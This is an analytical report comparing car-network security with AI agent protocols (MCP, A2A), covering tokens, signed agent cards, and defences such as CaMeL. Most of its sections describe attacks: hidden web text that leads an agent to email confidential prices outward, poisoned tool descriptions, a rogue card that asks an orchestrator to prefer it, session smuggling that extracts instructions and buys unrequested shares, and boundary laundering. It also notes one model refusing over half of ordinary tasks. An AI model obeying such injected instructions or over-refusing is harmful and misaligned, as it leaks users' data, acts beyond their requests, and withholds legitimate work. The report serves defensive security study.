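An encrypted connection, such as the HTTPS that websites use, stops outsiders from reading or altering messages between two computers. The server normally proves that it controls its web address, but the client usually doesn't prove its identity. The protection covers only that one connection, so if a gateway decrypts a tool call and sends it on over a second connection, the server relies on the gateway not to change it.

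A bearer token shows that the sender has a credential, but it is not tied to what the message contains. The same token can accompany a request to read a file and a request to delete it. The client sends the token with every request, like a password, so keeping it secret depends on an encrypted connection. On a broadcast network such as CAN, the first use would expose it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that tokens can also leak from a client's storage or a server's logs, and that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate. In SecOC, by contrast, ECUs send codes made with the key without ever sending the key.

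A signature on each message covers its contents. Anyone with the sender's public key can check the signature, even months later or after the message has passed through several other programs. If someone changes a quantity from 10 to 100 on the way, the signature no longer matches.

MCP's authorization rules rely on encrypted connections and bearer tokens rather than a signature on each message. When one client talks directly to one server, this gives most of the protection that signatures would. It gives less when a token leaks, or when other agents handle a message before it reaches the program that acts on it.

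### How MCP ties a token to one server

Suppose the restaurant's assistant connects to the stock server and also to a recipe service run by another company. If the recipe service received a token that the stock server would accept, that company could use it to read the restaurant's stock data. MCP's rules are meant to prevent this by making each token valid for only one server.

The assistant gets its token from an authorization server, which asks the user to log in and approve access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the assistant to name the MCP server it wants to use, both when it sends the user to log in and when it collects the token, so that the MCP server can reject tokens meant for other servers. An MCP server that needs data from another service must get a separate token for that service instead of forwarding the one it received.

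The scheme depends on the client, the authorization server and the server all implementing it. The client has to name the server even if the authorization server ignores the information, and some authorization servers don't support it. WorkOS (2026) reported in September that developers still widely omitted both the client's naming of the server and the server's check. WorkOS sells login services, so it has an interest in making the rules sound difficult, but its claim is consistent with the NSA's finding that many implementations had no authentication at all.

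A second rule protects the login. An assistant with ten MCP servers may deal with ten authorization servers, and an attacker might run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the assistant is tricked into sending the attacker a login code or token that an honest authorization server issued. To prevent this, the assistant records which authorization server it is using before it sends the user to log in. The reply should name the server that issued it, and the assistant must stop if the two names don't match exactly.

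Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the release candidate for the July revision, described this check as a low-effort defence against an attack that is more common when one client uses many servers. However, the client may skip the check if an authorization server neither includes its name nor has advertised that it will. The maintainers expect a later revision to require the name.

Web security already uses these methods. Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the changes apply established practice to MCP, where a single task can involve many servers and organisations. Agent developers have an advantage over carmakers because they can reuse methods that web companies have tested for years, while AUTOSAR had to fit its codes into half of an eight-byte frame.

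Authorization is still optional in MCP. Even when developers use it, it may be unclear which program is calling, because the name a client supplies doesn't prove its identity. Model Context Protocol notes that one program on a user's computer may be able to impersonate another when requesting access, and recommends that authorization servers warn the user.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

In A2A, signatures cover the Agent Card but not individual messages. The card's owner first converts the card to a standard form, with fixed ordering and spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same text. The owner then signs that text with a private key. A client that fetches the card converts it the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key.

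Checking the signature on an agent's card can expose what Ghumare, citing the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls shadowing. In this attack, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. But the attacker can also remove the copied signature or sign the altered card with a different key.

Neither trick works if the client accepts only cards signed with a key it already trusts, but A2A does not require this. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, owners may sign their cards, and clients should verify signatures when they are present. A client that did only this would accept an unsigned copy. A signature can also include the address of the key that verifies it, and a client that fetches whatever key the card points to confirms only that the card's author has a key. The client's operator therefore has to decide in advance which keys to accept and what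 to do when one is withdrawn.

Where the owner keeps the private key also matters. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes a server that signs its own card and re-signs it whenever a program modifies it for a particular request. This saves work, but the server must be able to use the key at any time. An intruder who took over the server could presumably get a false card signed, just as modified software on the Jeep's chip could have obtained valid codes.

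The signature covers only the card. The tasks and replies that follow depend on the encrypted connection and any credentials the card requires. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a card doesn't have to require any. The paper also stresses that a correctly signed card may still contain false claims about what an agent can do.

Few organisations publish cards where anyone can find them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains for a card at the standard address and found 310 valid ones. The search would miss agents inside companies or listed in private directories, so A2A is probably more common than this count suggests. But it still seems rare for strangers' agents to find each other on the open internet, as in the fish supplier example.

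### Agents that pretend to be something else

*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* appeared in April 2025, the month Google launched A2A, and warned that an attacker could impersonate an agent and receive its tasks by publishing a false card at a malicious address. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) attributes part of the risk to A2A's decentralised design, since no central body verifies agents when they join. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a later experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which altered cards redirected orchestrators to an attacker's address.

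LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a simple demonstration in which a consultant at the security company set up an orchestrator with four dummy agents, including a currency converter and a rogue. The rogue's card described the agent as good at everything and included a request that the orchestrator prefer it. When the consultant asked for an exchange rate, the model identified the currency agent as the direct match, but went back and forth and selected the rogue. In a real system, the rogue would then have received the user's data and could have returned a false rate.

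This was one question to one model, with every agent on the same computer, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work. The rogue agent pretended to be better at the job instead of using another agent's name, and a signature would not have exposed that pretense. In LevelBlue's scenario, the attacker has broken into an agent that already belongs to the system and might also have that agent's signing key.

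Signed cards would help most against someone outside the system who imitates a known agent. If the restaurant has ordered from the same supplier for years and accepts only cards signed with that supplier's key, it will reject a copied card with a different address. Signed cards would help much less when the orchestrator is comparing suppliers it has never used.

### BodySnatcher

In January 2026 the security company AppOmni published details of a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal work. Aaron Costello, who discovered the flaw, named it BodySnatcher because it let an outsider act as any user. ServiceNow said in its advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another "and perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform".

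ServiceNow lets outside programs, such as a company's chat system, pass messages to its chatbot. The outside program must present a secret, and ServiceNow must then identify the employee who is writing. AppOmni found that ServiceNow got both steps wrong when it added connections for AI agents. The new connections used the same secret in every customer's installation, so anyone who learned it could send messages to all of them. The connections also identified the employee by email address alone, with no password or second proof of identity.

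An attacker who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore instruct AI agents in the administrator's name. In Costello's demonstration, an agent that ServiceNow supplied as an example created a new account with full administrator rights.

The A2A interface itself required callers to log in. It then converted their requests into the older chatbot interface's format and placed them in the chatbot's queue. Costello sent messages in that format directly through the chatbot interface, which did not require the same login. The Toyota thieves had similarly skipped the check on the wireless key and forged the message that followed it. In both systems, a strong check at one entrance was of little use because the components behind it accepted the same message from elsewhere.

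Costello thought the impersonation would have been a fairly minor problem without the agents. An attacker could have sent a misleading message to a human in IT support but would not have seen the reply. The agents made it serious because they could carry out the attacker's request. ServiceNow classified the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, according to GCVE, a public vulnerability database. That category fits the example agent, which could create records anywhere in the system until ServiceNow removed it.

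Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later for most of the installations it hosts. It also gave patches to customers who run their own. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

A separate secret for each customer would have kept out most strangers, much as Toyota's separate keys limit what someone can do after extracting one. But any program with a valid secret could still have named any employee, because the connection authenticated the program without requiring proof that the employee had taken part.

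### Keys that have to work between companies

Carmakers had good reasons to delay message authentication. A CAN frame has little room for an authentication code, extra hardware for millions of cars costs money, and a new ECU may have to exchange messages with an old design that can't check codes. But a car has the advantage that its set of ECUs is nearly fixed, so the factory can install the keys and a mechanic can write a new one when replacing a part.

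Agent systems can accommodate signatures more easily than CAN, but their membership is less stable. Messages between agents are often thousands of bytes long, so a 64-byte signature adds very little, and checking one takes a tiny fraction of the time a language model needs to reply. But the agents involved can change from one order to the next. The restaurant, for example, may find a supplier on Thursday, use it for one order and never contact it again.

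Shared secrets work poorly here because the two companies would have to exchange one before the first order. Public keys are easier to distribute, but the restaurant still has to find out whose key it has. The certificates behind HTTPS connect a key to a web address. They can show that a card came from the supplier's website, but not that the supplier is honest or that its agent has authority to agree a price.

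IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft and not an adopted standard, would give agents credentials that an issuer signs and other agents can verify, revealing only the details an exchange requires. For example, a trade association might issue one to each member. The restaurant would then have to trust the association instead of judging every supplier itself. That is less work for the restaurant, but the association has to check its members properly and withdraw credentials quickly when a key leaks. Carmakers avoid this problem because one company controls all the keys in a car.

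Agents also rewrite messages as they pass them on. A car's gateway can copy a protected frame from one bus to another unchanged, so the frame's authentication code still matches when it arrives. But when the restaurant's manager types "get us enough salmon for the weekend", the orchestrator turns this into an order for 12 kilograms by Friday. If the manager had signed the request, the signature would cover the original sentence, not the order. The supplier can verify that the restaurant's orchestrator wrote the order, but has to trust that the order matches what the manager wanted.

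The manager could sign the finished order instead. This gives the supplier better evidence, but the manager has to read and approve each order. That seems reasonable for a large purchase, but few managers would want to do it for every tool call.

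## Genuine senders that pass on hostile instructions

A supplier that checks the signature on an order can confirm which orchestrator wrote it, but not what led the orchestrator to write it. The second question hardly arises on a CAN bus, because each message is a number with a fixed meaning. Agents often exchange free text, which the receiving model has to interpret. The third premise of the argument from precedent is that receivers on the Jeep's channels obeyed whatever arrived, and the fifth is that agent channels are similar in such respects. The analogy is weakest here, because an agent can receive a genuine message from a genuine sender and still end up working for an attacker.

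### Fixed meanings and free text

The engineers who programmed the Jeep's steering ECU decided in advance what it would do with each message it recognised. A false number in a parking command could turn the wheel the wrong way, but no number could make the ECU unlock the doors.

A language model has no such list of responses. Its tools limit what it can do, but any text in its input may affect which tool it calls and the values it passes. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent chooses its next action from an input that contains both instructions and data.

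One of the Jeep's channels was nearly as open-ended, since the navigation software's D-Bus function ran any command it received. Checking who was calling would have stopped the attackers, because they were strangers to the system. An agent, however, can receive hostile text from a component that passes every such check.

### Forgery, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Agent systems are also vulnerable to forgery, which means sending a message under someone else's name. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, waited for a user's click before it ran certain built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's email. Checking where the click came from would stop this, just as message authentication would have stopped the false parking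 commands in the Jeep.

An attacker doesn't need a false identity for prompt injection, only a way to put text where a model will read it. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that falls for this as "honest but vulnerable". Such an agent doesn't aim to work against its user, but it may mistake outside material for guidance on what to do.

A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user without that permission gave the compiler the billing file's name as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

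Authentication would not have saved the billing file that Hardy's compiler overwrote. The operating system correctly identified the compiler, which was allowed to write there, but had no record that the file's name came from the user. Prompt injection is only one way to create a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler shows. An injection that only makes a model write a misleading summary does not create one, because the attacker has not borrowed any authority.

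### Valid signatures at every hop

Suppose the restaurant's manager asks the assistant to compare salmon prices online and email a summary to the chef. The orchestrator has a research agent read the web pages, then sends the summary with an email tool. The orchestrator's input also contains the prices the restaurant now pays, which the manager pasted in that morning and considers confidential. Every component signs its messages, and every receiver checks the signatures.

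One of the web pages contains a line of white text on a white background. The line is a request, worded as a routine step, for whoever is comparing prices to send their current prices to an outside address.

| Hop | Check | Result | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to orchestrator | Manager's signature | Valid | A request to compare prices and email the chef |
| Orchestrator to research agent | Orchestrator's signature | Valid | A request to read suppliers' price pages |
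| Website to research agent | Website's certificate | Valid | Prices and the hidden line |
| Research agent to orchestrator | Research agent's signature | Valid | A summary that repeats the hidden line as a recommended step |
| Orchestrator to email tool | Orchestrator's signature and token | Valid | One email to the chef and one to the outside address |

A stranger now has the restaurant's prices, although nobody forged, altered or replayed a message. The website's certificate is valid whether the site's owner wrote the hidden line or a visitor left it in a comment. The research agent's signature is valid because the agent did write the summary. At the last hop, the email tool receives an ordinary call from an orchestrator that is allowed to send email. To refuse the second message, the tool would need a record that the address came from a web page, and none of the signatures provide one.

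An investigator could still use the signatures to trace the summary back to the research agent. The NSA recommends adding them to sensitive MCP messages, along with expiry times and replay protection, but these measures alone would not stop the second email from being sent. The NSA also recommends treating every tool's and model's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the component that produced it has been vetted.

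Attackers already plant hostile instructions in web pages. Google researchers repeatedly scanned an archive of web pages and found a 32% increase in malicious prompt injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

### Attacks through tool descriptions

The hostile text can also be in a tool's description, which a model reads before it calls any tool. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a malicious server's tool description led an assistant to expose messages from a trusted server. The NSA cites the security company Invariant Labs for this demonstration.

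Stricter authentication would have done little to stop that attack. The malicious server sent the description under its own name, over a connection the user had set up. The trusted WhatsApp server then received a request from the assistant it was meant to serve. The assistant was the confused deputy, because it could read messages that the attacker's server could not. The NSA gives no success rate, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

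Agent Cards create a similar weakness in A2A. In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen traces it to the step that puts the text of an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions. LevelBlue's rogue agent exploited the same weakness by including in its card a request that the orchestrator prefer it.

Li and colleagues explain why reviewing each tool before installing it may not be enough. Their example is an add-on for sending mail, whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. A harmless version has a description that tells the model to fill in a fixed template. A malicious version has identical code, but its description tells the model to copy in a password. A reviewer who inspects only the code will reach the same verdict on both.

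A reviewer can also read the description, but if the reviewer is a language model, the attacker's text can influence the review too. Li and colleagues prove that if a review gives the same verdict to a safe version and a leaking one, and must never exempt a leaking one from runtime checks, then it cannot exempt the safe one either. The result doesn't apply to a review that can tell the two apart.

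### Agent session smuggling

The attacker in the WhatsApp case had to write the text in advance. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent adapts its text during the exchange. The attack misuses the questions that a remote agent may ask before it completes a task, like the fish supplier's question about trout.

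The researchers built a financial assistant and a malicious research assistant. In the first demonstration, a user asked the financial assistant for a briefing on AI market news, and it passed the request to the research assistant. Before replying, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. Its log has 17 entries between the original request and the final reply.

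In the second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for, then returned the news. An ordinary chat application would probably have shown the user only the final answer.

Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in A2A and had not seen attackers use the technique. The two staged demonstrations don't provide a success rate, but they show the limits of signed cards. A signed card would have correctly confirmed that the research assistant was the agent it claimed to be. Unit 42 recommends signed cards against impersonation and acknowledges that they do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent.

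Its preferred defence is to pause before any sensitive action and ask the user through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a push notification. This would probably have stopped the share purchase. It would have done less to prevent the leak, because each disclosure was an answer to a question and a user is unlikely to approve every sentence that two agents exchange.

### Protocol pivoting and the fixes at Google and JPMorgan

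An attacker who influences an agent through one protocol may gain access to things reachable only through another. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin called this protocol pivoting in the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting*. The preprint presents it as a new class of attack and argues that the designers of each agent protocol built its security as if it would run alone.

Mohiuddin set out the steps in an Internet-Draft the following month, under the surname Syed. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes a chain that starts when an injected instruction enters material that an agent reads. The agent then calls an MCP tool on an internal service. It next delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. The second agent then negotiates with an outside company under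 the first agent's identity.

In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed a flaw Mohiuddin found in their MCP servers. The flaw was server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches an address that someone supplies without checking where it leads. Whoever influences the agent can then make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Despite the word "forgery", the request really does come from the server and uses the server's position inside the network, which makes the flaw a standard example of a confused deputy.

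Google's flaw had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents, and according to Mohiuddin, one checked addresses against an approved list while the other fetched from any address. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the mistake did not come from Amazon's code. Mohiuddin also said that five US federal MCP servers still had open findings.

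He had predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes are good evidence that the mistake is common, but weaker evidence of how common it is, because one researcher went looking for it and the report does not include the number of servers he examined without finding it.

The fixes do not settle whether protocol pivoting is a new class of attack. Server-side request forgery was a familiar problem in web applications long before MCP, and each of the five flaws was in a single server. None of the fixes shows an attacker crossing from one agent protocol to another. Mohiuddin's own draft makes more cautious claims than the preprint. In it, he describes pivoting as a pattern of lateral movement, meaning an intruder's progress from one system to the next, and acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within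 MCP. He leaves testing his scanner on production systems to future work.

Valasek and Miller crossed from D-Bus to CAN in the Jeep, so crossing protocols is not a new idea. With AI agents, plain text can cross because the agents themselves carry the instruction from one protocol to the next, and this may be new.

### Whether models obey other agents more readily

Some researchers think models comply more readily with other agents than with people. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware on a test machine. In one setup, a user gave the model the command directly. In another, the model retrieved a document containing the hidden command while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that could run it.

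The direct request worked on 17 of the 18 models, and the hidden document worked on 15. The request from another agent worked on all 18, including three that had resisted one or both of the other attacks.

These figures count a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in any run. Lupinacci and colleagues used six versions of the prompt, with up to three runs each. A model that complied only one time in 20 would have about a 60% chance of failing at least once in 18 runs. Repeated runs alone don't explain the result for peer agents, because the most effective version of that attack worked on every model, compared with about 78% of cases for the most effective hidden document.

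It is less clear that trust between agents caused the difference, because the third setup changed the wording and the agent's role as well as the sender. In the first two setups, the command came with pushy text, such as a demand to act without asking for confirmation, which may have made the models suspicious. In the third, the second agent received the command alone. Its only job was to carry out the instructions it received, so refusing the command would have meant refusing its role.

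The result reversed in one test, when Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. The direct and hidden-document attacks still worked, because the models passed extra commands along with the computer's address. The attack through a peer agent failed, because the second agent extracted only the address. With a more flexible file-search tool, all three models were vulnerable again.

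Newer models do much better in related tests, though these tests don't compare requests from a user with requests from a peer agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases per model in systems where an orchestrator delegates work to specialised agents. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which Lupinacci and colleagues had tested. The rate was 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and zero with GPT-5.5.

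Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that Fable 5's attack rate of zero does not mean it is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model in large tests. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the ordinary tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark. This tendency to refuse may have lowered its attack rate.

An attacker may also get a different result by putting the same text somewhere else. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times more often, on average, when it was in a software project's documentation files than when it was elsewhere. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the text and only sometimes refused it.

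The third premise, that receivers obey whatever arrives, is too strong for current agents, which obey only some of the instructions they receive. How many they obey depends on the model and on details an attacker can vary, so a builder can't rely on an agent to refuse a hostile instruction the way a carmaker can rely on an ECU to ignore a message it doesn't recognise.

### Whether cars have the same problem

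Someone defending the Jeep comparison could reply that attackers who take over an ECU with a valid key can also make it send false messages that pass authentication. The steering ECU would accept those messages, just as the email tool accepted the orchestrator's call.

The reply is right about what authentication can prove, but the two attacks require different things. Valasek and Miller had to replace a chip's software before the Jeep's radio would send false messages. In the restaurant example, the attacker only had to write a sentence on a web page. Every agent runs the software its developer released, so code signing would not detect the attack.

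Cars can also be misled without a change to their software. A sensor that misreads its surroundings will send the wrong reading in a properly authenticated message. Cars and agents still differ, because a misled speed sensor can send only a wrong speed, whereas text that misleads a research agent can contain instructions for anything the agents further along are able to do.

Misleading text can also spread from one agent to the next, which a false speed reading cannot do between cars. The worm that Valasek and Miller warned of would have had to break into each car's radio in turn. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one altered image was given to a single agent. The image spread through the agents' ordinary messages, without the attacker needing access to the channels between them, and overrode the safety training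 of more than a million others.

The fifth premise is therefore false for this kind of attack. Agent channels resemble the Jeep's when strangers can send messages on them, but not when the hostile content comes from a legitimate participant that has read and followed instructions it should have ignored.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Hardy's operating system could have protected the billing file if it had recorded that the file's name came from the user. Several defences for agents keep this kind of record. They treat the problem as one of information flow, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes as tracking where information originates, how it spreads and whether it may influence a sensitive action. Such a defence can work even when the text doesn't look malicious.

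The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model writes a short program for the task based on the user's request, without reading any outside material. A quarantined model reads that material, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program.

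In the restaurant, the planning model would receive the manager's request and write a program that reads the price pages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails the summary to the chef. The hidden line would reach only the quarantined model. It could spoil the summary but not add a second email, because the program would already be complete.

This separation still leaves the data open to manipulation. Suppose the manager instead wants to email a question to the address on a supplier's website. The program takes the address from the page, so an attacker who can change the page can redirect the email. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy, which might forbid sending confidential prices to an address taken from a website.

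An ordinary sandbox can't make that distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. Unlike a signature, the record stays with data that a program has copied into something new.

### Losing track between agents

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested several agents working together, each protected by CaMeL. Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that could send email and Slack messages. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the information to an outside email address as well.

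The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model treated the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added an email to the outside address. A signature on the request would have been valid, since the orchestrator had written the request.

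Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They argue that if a system has more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, and its agents can do reasonably flexible work, there is always some request that lets outside data change an agent's plan.

A proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model can refer to by name but can't read. For example, the orchestrator's instruction might be to send the attached summary to the chef, with the summary itself in the data part. The software that runs the plans blocks any call whose instruction part contains something derived from a tool's output.

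Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks were not designed to target the boundary, but an attacker who knew that the agents used CaMeL presumably would, so the 0.2% figure may understate the risk of running CaMeL separately in each agent.

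### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and multi-CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that an orchestrator shares among four agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points with CaMeL and less than one more with multi-CaMeL. The loss seems to shrink as models improve, but failing about one more task in seven is still a serious drawback for many businesses.

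Much of the disadvantage comes from planning before seeing the data. The planning model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool's description. The plan also has to cover events that might occur. The restaurant's program could accept the discounted trout only if the planning model had included a step for substitutes. A data part that can hold free text is more flexible than the fixed order form, but the supplier's comments still can't change the plan.

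Even with this protection and a sound plan, outside data can determine which of the planned steps the program takes, so a false price could send the order to the wrong supplier. The experiments used no data policies, so they show that multi-CaMeL protects the plan, but not how well it prevents leaks within a valid plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that such a guarantee holds only where data is tracked, and that designers often relax the tracking to keep a system usable, which makes it harder to audit.

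Two successors from 2026 try to make the checks more practical. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole planned program before any tool runs. It maps the program's possible paths and tests each one against rules, such as a ban on disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets that path as an example and tries again. This avoids discovering a violation halfway through an expensive task. However, CaMeLoT can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops and assumes the worst about them.

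PACE, by Li and colleagues, checks each tool call just before it runs. It turns the user's authenticated request into a list of permitted effects, with limits on matters such as resources and budget, and nothing the model writes can extend that list. It also traces whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced the call. Across eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack rate outright in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Agents lost at most three percentage points of their normal performance. Most of the security gain came from checking effects against the user's request.

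That penalty is much smaller than CaMeL's, although the benchmarks differ. The version Li and colleagues tested was also looser than the one their proofs cover, because it could restore some calls that the tracing had blocked. Attackers who adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets, but 30 is too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent. Tracing can also miss secrets that a model has paraphrased or translated.

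### Origin records between companies

These defences are easiest to apply when one organisation runs all the agents, because it can make every component keep the records. The restaurant could do this for its own orchestrator, research agent and email tool. It could also mark everything from the fish supplier as untrusted without the supplier's cooperation.

The supplier has a harder problem because its agent exists to take requests from outsiders, so it can't refuse an instruction merely because an outsider sent it. The supplier can still use a message's origin to help decide what the message may trigger. It might let any customer ask for a price, let only customers with an account place an order, and let nobody outside the company change a price or see another customer's purchases.

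The restaurant might also attach its own records showing the supplier which parts of an order came from the manager and which came from a web page. A signature could prove that the restaurant had attached the records, but the supplier would still have to trust that the restaurant's software had labelled each part correctly.

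## Plausibility checks and detection at the receiving end

A supplier that can't tell what led an orchestrator to write an order can still check whether the order makes sense. Some of the Jeep's ECUs checked CAN messages in a similar way. The third premise of the argument from precedent, that receivers obeyed whatever arrived, is therefore too strong for both the car and current agents.

### What the Jeep's ECUs refused

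The Jeep's simplest messages, which locked the doors or flashed the turn signals, contained only a command, and the receiving ECUs carried it out. Other messages had to get past a checksum, a speed limit or a test for contradictions.

The message that set the rev counter ended with a number that rose with each message, followed by the manufacturer's own checksum. Neither was an obstacle, because the researchers had already worked out the checksum formula from a spare part, and anyone listening to the bus could see the last number and continue from there.

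Most ECUs ignored diagnostic messages when the car was moving above a certain speed, which limited the most dangerous attacks in the 2015 paper to slow-moving cars. But Valasek and Miller pointed out that an attacker might get around this check by forging the speed reading the ECU used.

The Jeep's collision prevention system applies the brakes when the car ahead stops suddenly. Miller and Valasek identified the message it uses to do this and sent forged copies, while the real system kept sending messages not to brake. The brake ECU detected the conflict and switched collision prevention off.

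Valasek and Miller had earlier studied a Toyota Prius whose brake ECU acted on whichever message arrived more often, so they could apply the brakes by flooding the network with false messages.

The Jeep's response was safer, but it let an attacker disable collision prevention by sending contradictory messages. The driver still had the ordinary brakes, and losing an assistance feature is usually less dangerous than braking hard in traffic for no reason.

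The steering had a similar test for contradictions, which the researchers avoided by silencing the parking-assist ECU with a diagnostic message. That message worked only at low speed, so the speed restriction and the test together blocked this method at higher speeds.

These checks slowed the researchers but didn't stop them, because each one tested something an attacker could reproduce or change. In 2015 the pair were mainly interested in remote access and put little effort into defeating the checks. In their 2016 follow-up, they got past many of them. A more accurate version of the third premise is that some of the Jeep's receivers tested whether a message was plausible, but none of these tests established who had sent it.

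### Refusing a message without reporting it

If a receiver rejects a message without alerting anyone, the attacker can try again. The Jeep reported none of the hundreds of attacks that Miller recalled. The remote attack also left almost no forensic evidence, so an investigator examining the car afterwards might have found nothing unusual.

Refused messages could have been a useful warning. A request to bleed the brakes of a car on the highway has hardly any innocent explanation. The ECU already checked the car's speed before refusing, so recording the refusal would probably have taken little extra work.

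Sending that record to the manufacturer would have been harder. The Jeep's cellular connection was in the head unit, which the attackers controlled, so they could presumably have blocked any report sent through it. A record stored in another ECU could have survived for a mechanic to find, but only after the attack.

### How regular timing reveals forged messages

An intrusion detection system watches a network for signs of an attack and raises an alarm. On a CAN bus, the system can often use timing, because most messages have a fixed period (Hellemans, Le Jeune and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Real-Time Intrusion Detection System for Modern In-Vehicle Networks*). ECUs send messages at regular intervals because that is how they read their sensors and update their controls (*Relational Modelling for Automotive Cybersecurity*).

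Suppose an ECU sends a speed message every 10 milliseconds, or 100 times a second. If a forger adds false speed messages while the real ECU keeps sending, the total rises above 100 a second. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, cites earlier research in which forgers had to send 20 to 100 times as fast as the real ECU before the receiver acted on their messages. A program that counts messages would easily detect an increase that large, and it would probably have detected the flood that applied the Prius's brakes.

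Counting messages doesn't expose a forger who first silences the real ECU and then sends at the normal rate. *CANter*, by Longari, Galletti and colleagues, describes this as a way to evade standard detectors and presents a system that also checks for signs that an ECU has dropped off the bus.

The survey's experiments used the electronics of a 2014 Toyota Corolla and detectors from 17 published papers. One detector that relied on message frequency missed every false message that had replaced a genuine one at the same interval. It also missed every malicious diagnostic message, because diagnostic messages have no regular pattern even in normal use. Its accuracy still looked excellent, but in one of the diagnostic tests only 1.3% of the messages were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 98.7% of the time.

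For diagnostic messages, a simple rule might work better than learned timing. The system could raise an alarm whenever a diagnostic message would control part of a moving car. That would cover the engine and brake attacks on the Jeep. The rule would have to allow messages that only read data, since some legitimate devices send them while the car is being driven.

### False alarms in cars

Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested five detectors on seven public datasets of CAN traffic. One detector learns the usual order of message identifiers and treats unfamiliar sequences as attacks. On recordings from a Volvo, which the detector's designers had also used, its balanced accuracy was 99.81%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attack traffic that a detector flags and the share of normal traffic that it leaves alone. Neither share can exceed 100%,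 so this detector flagged at most 0.38% of the normal traffic.

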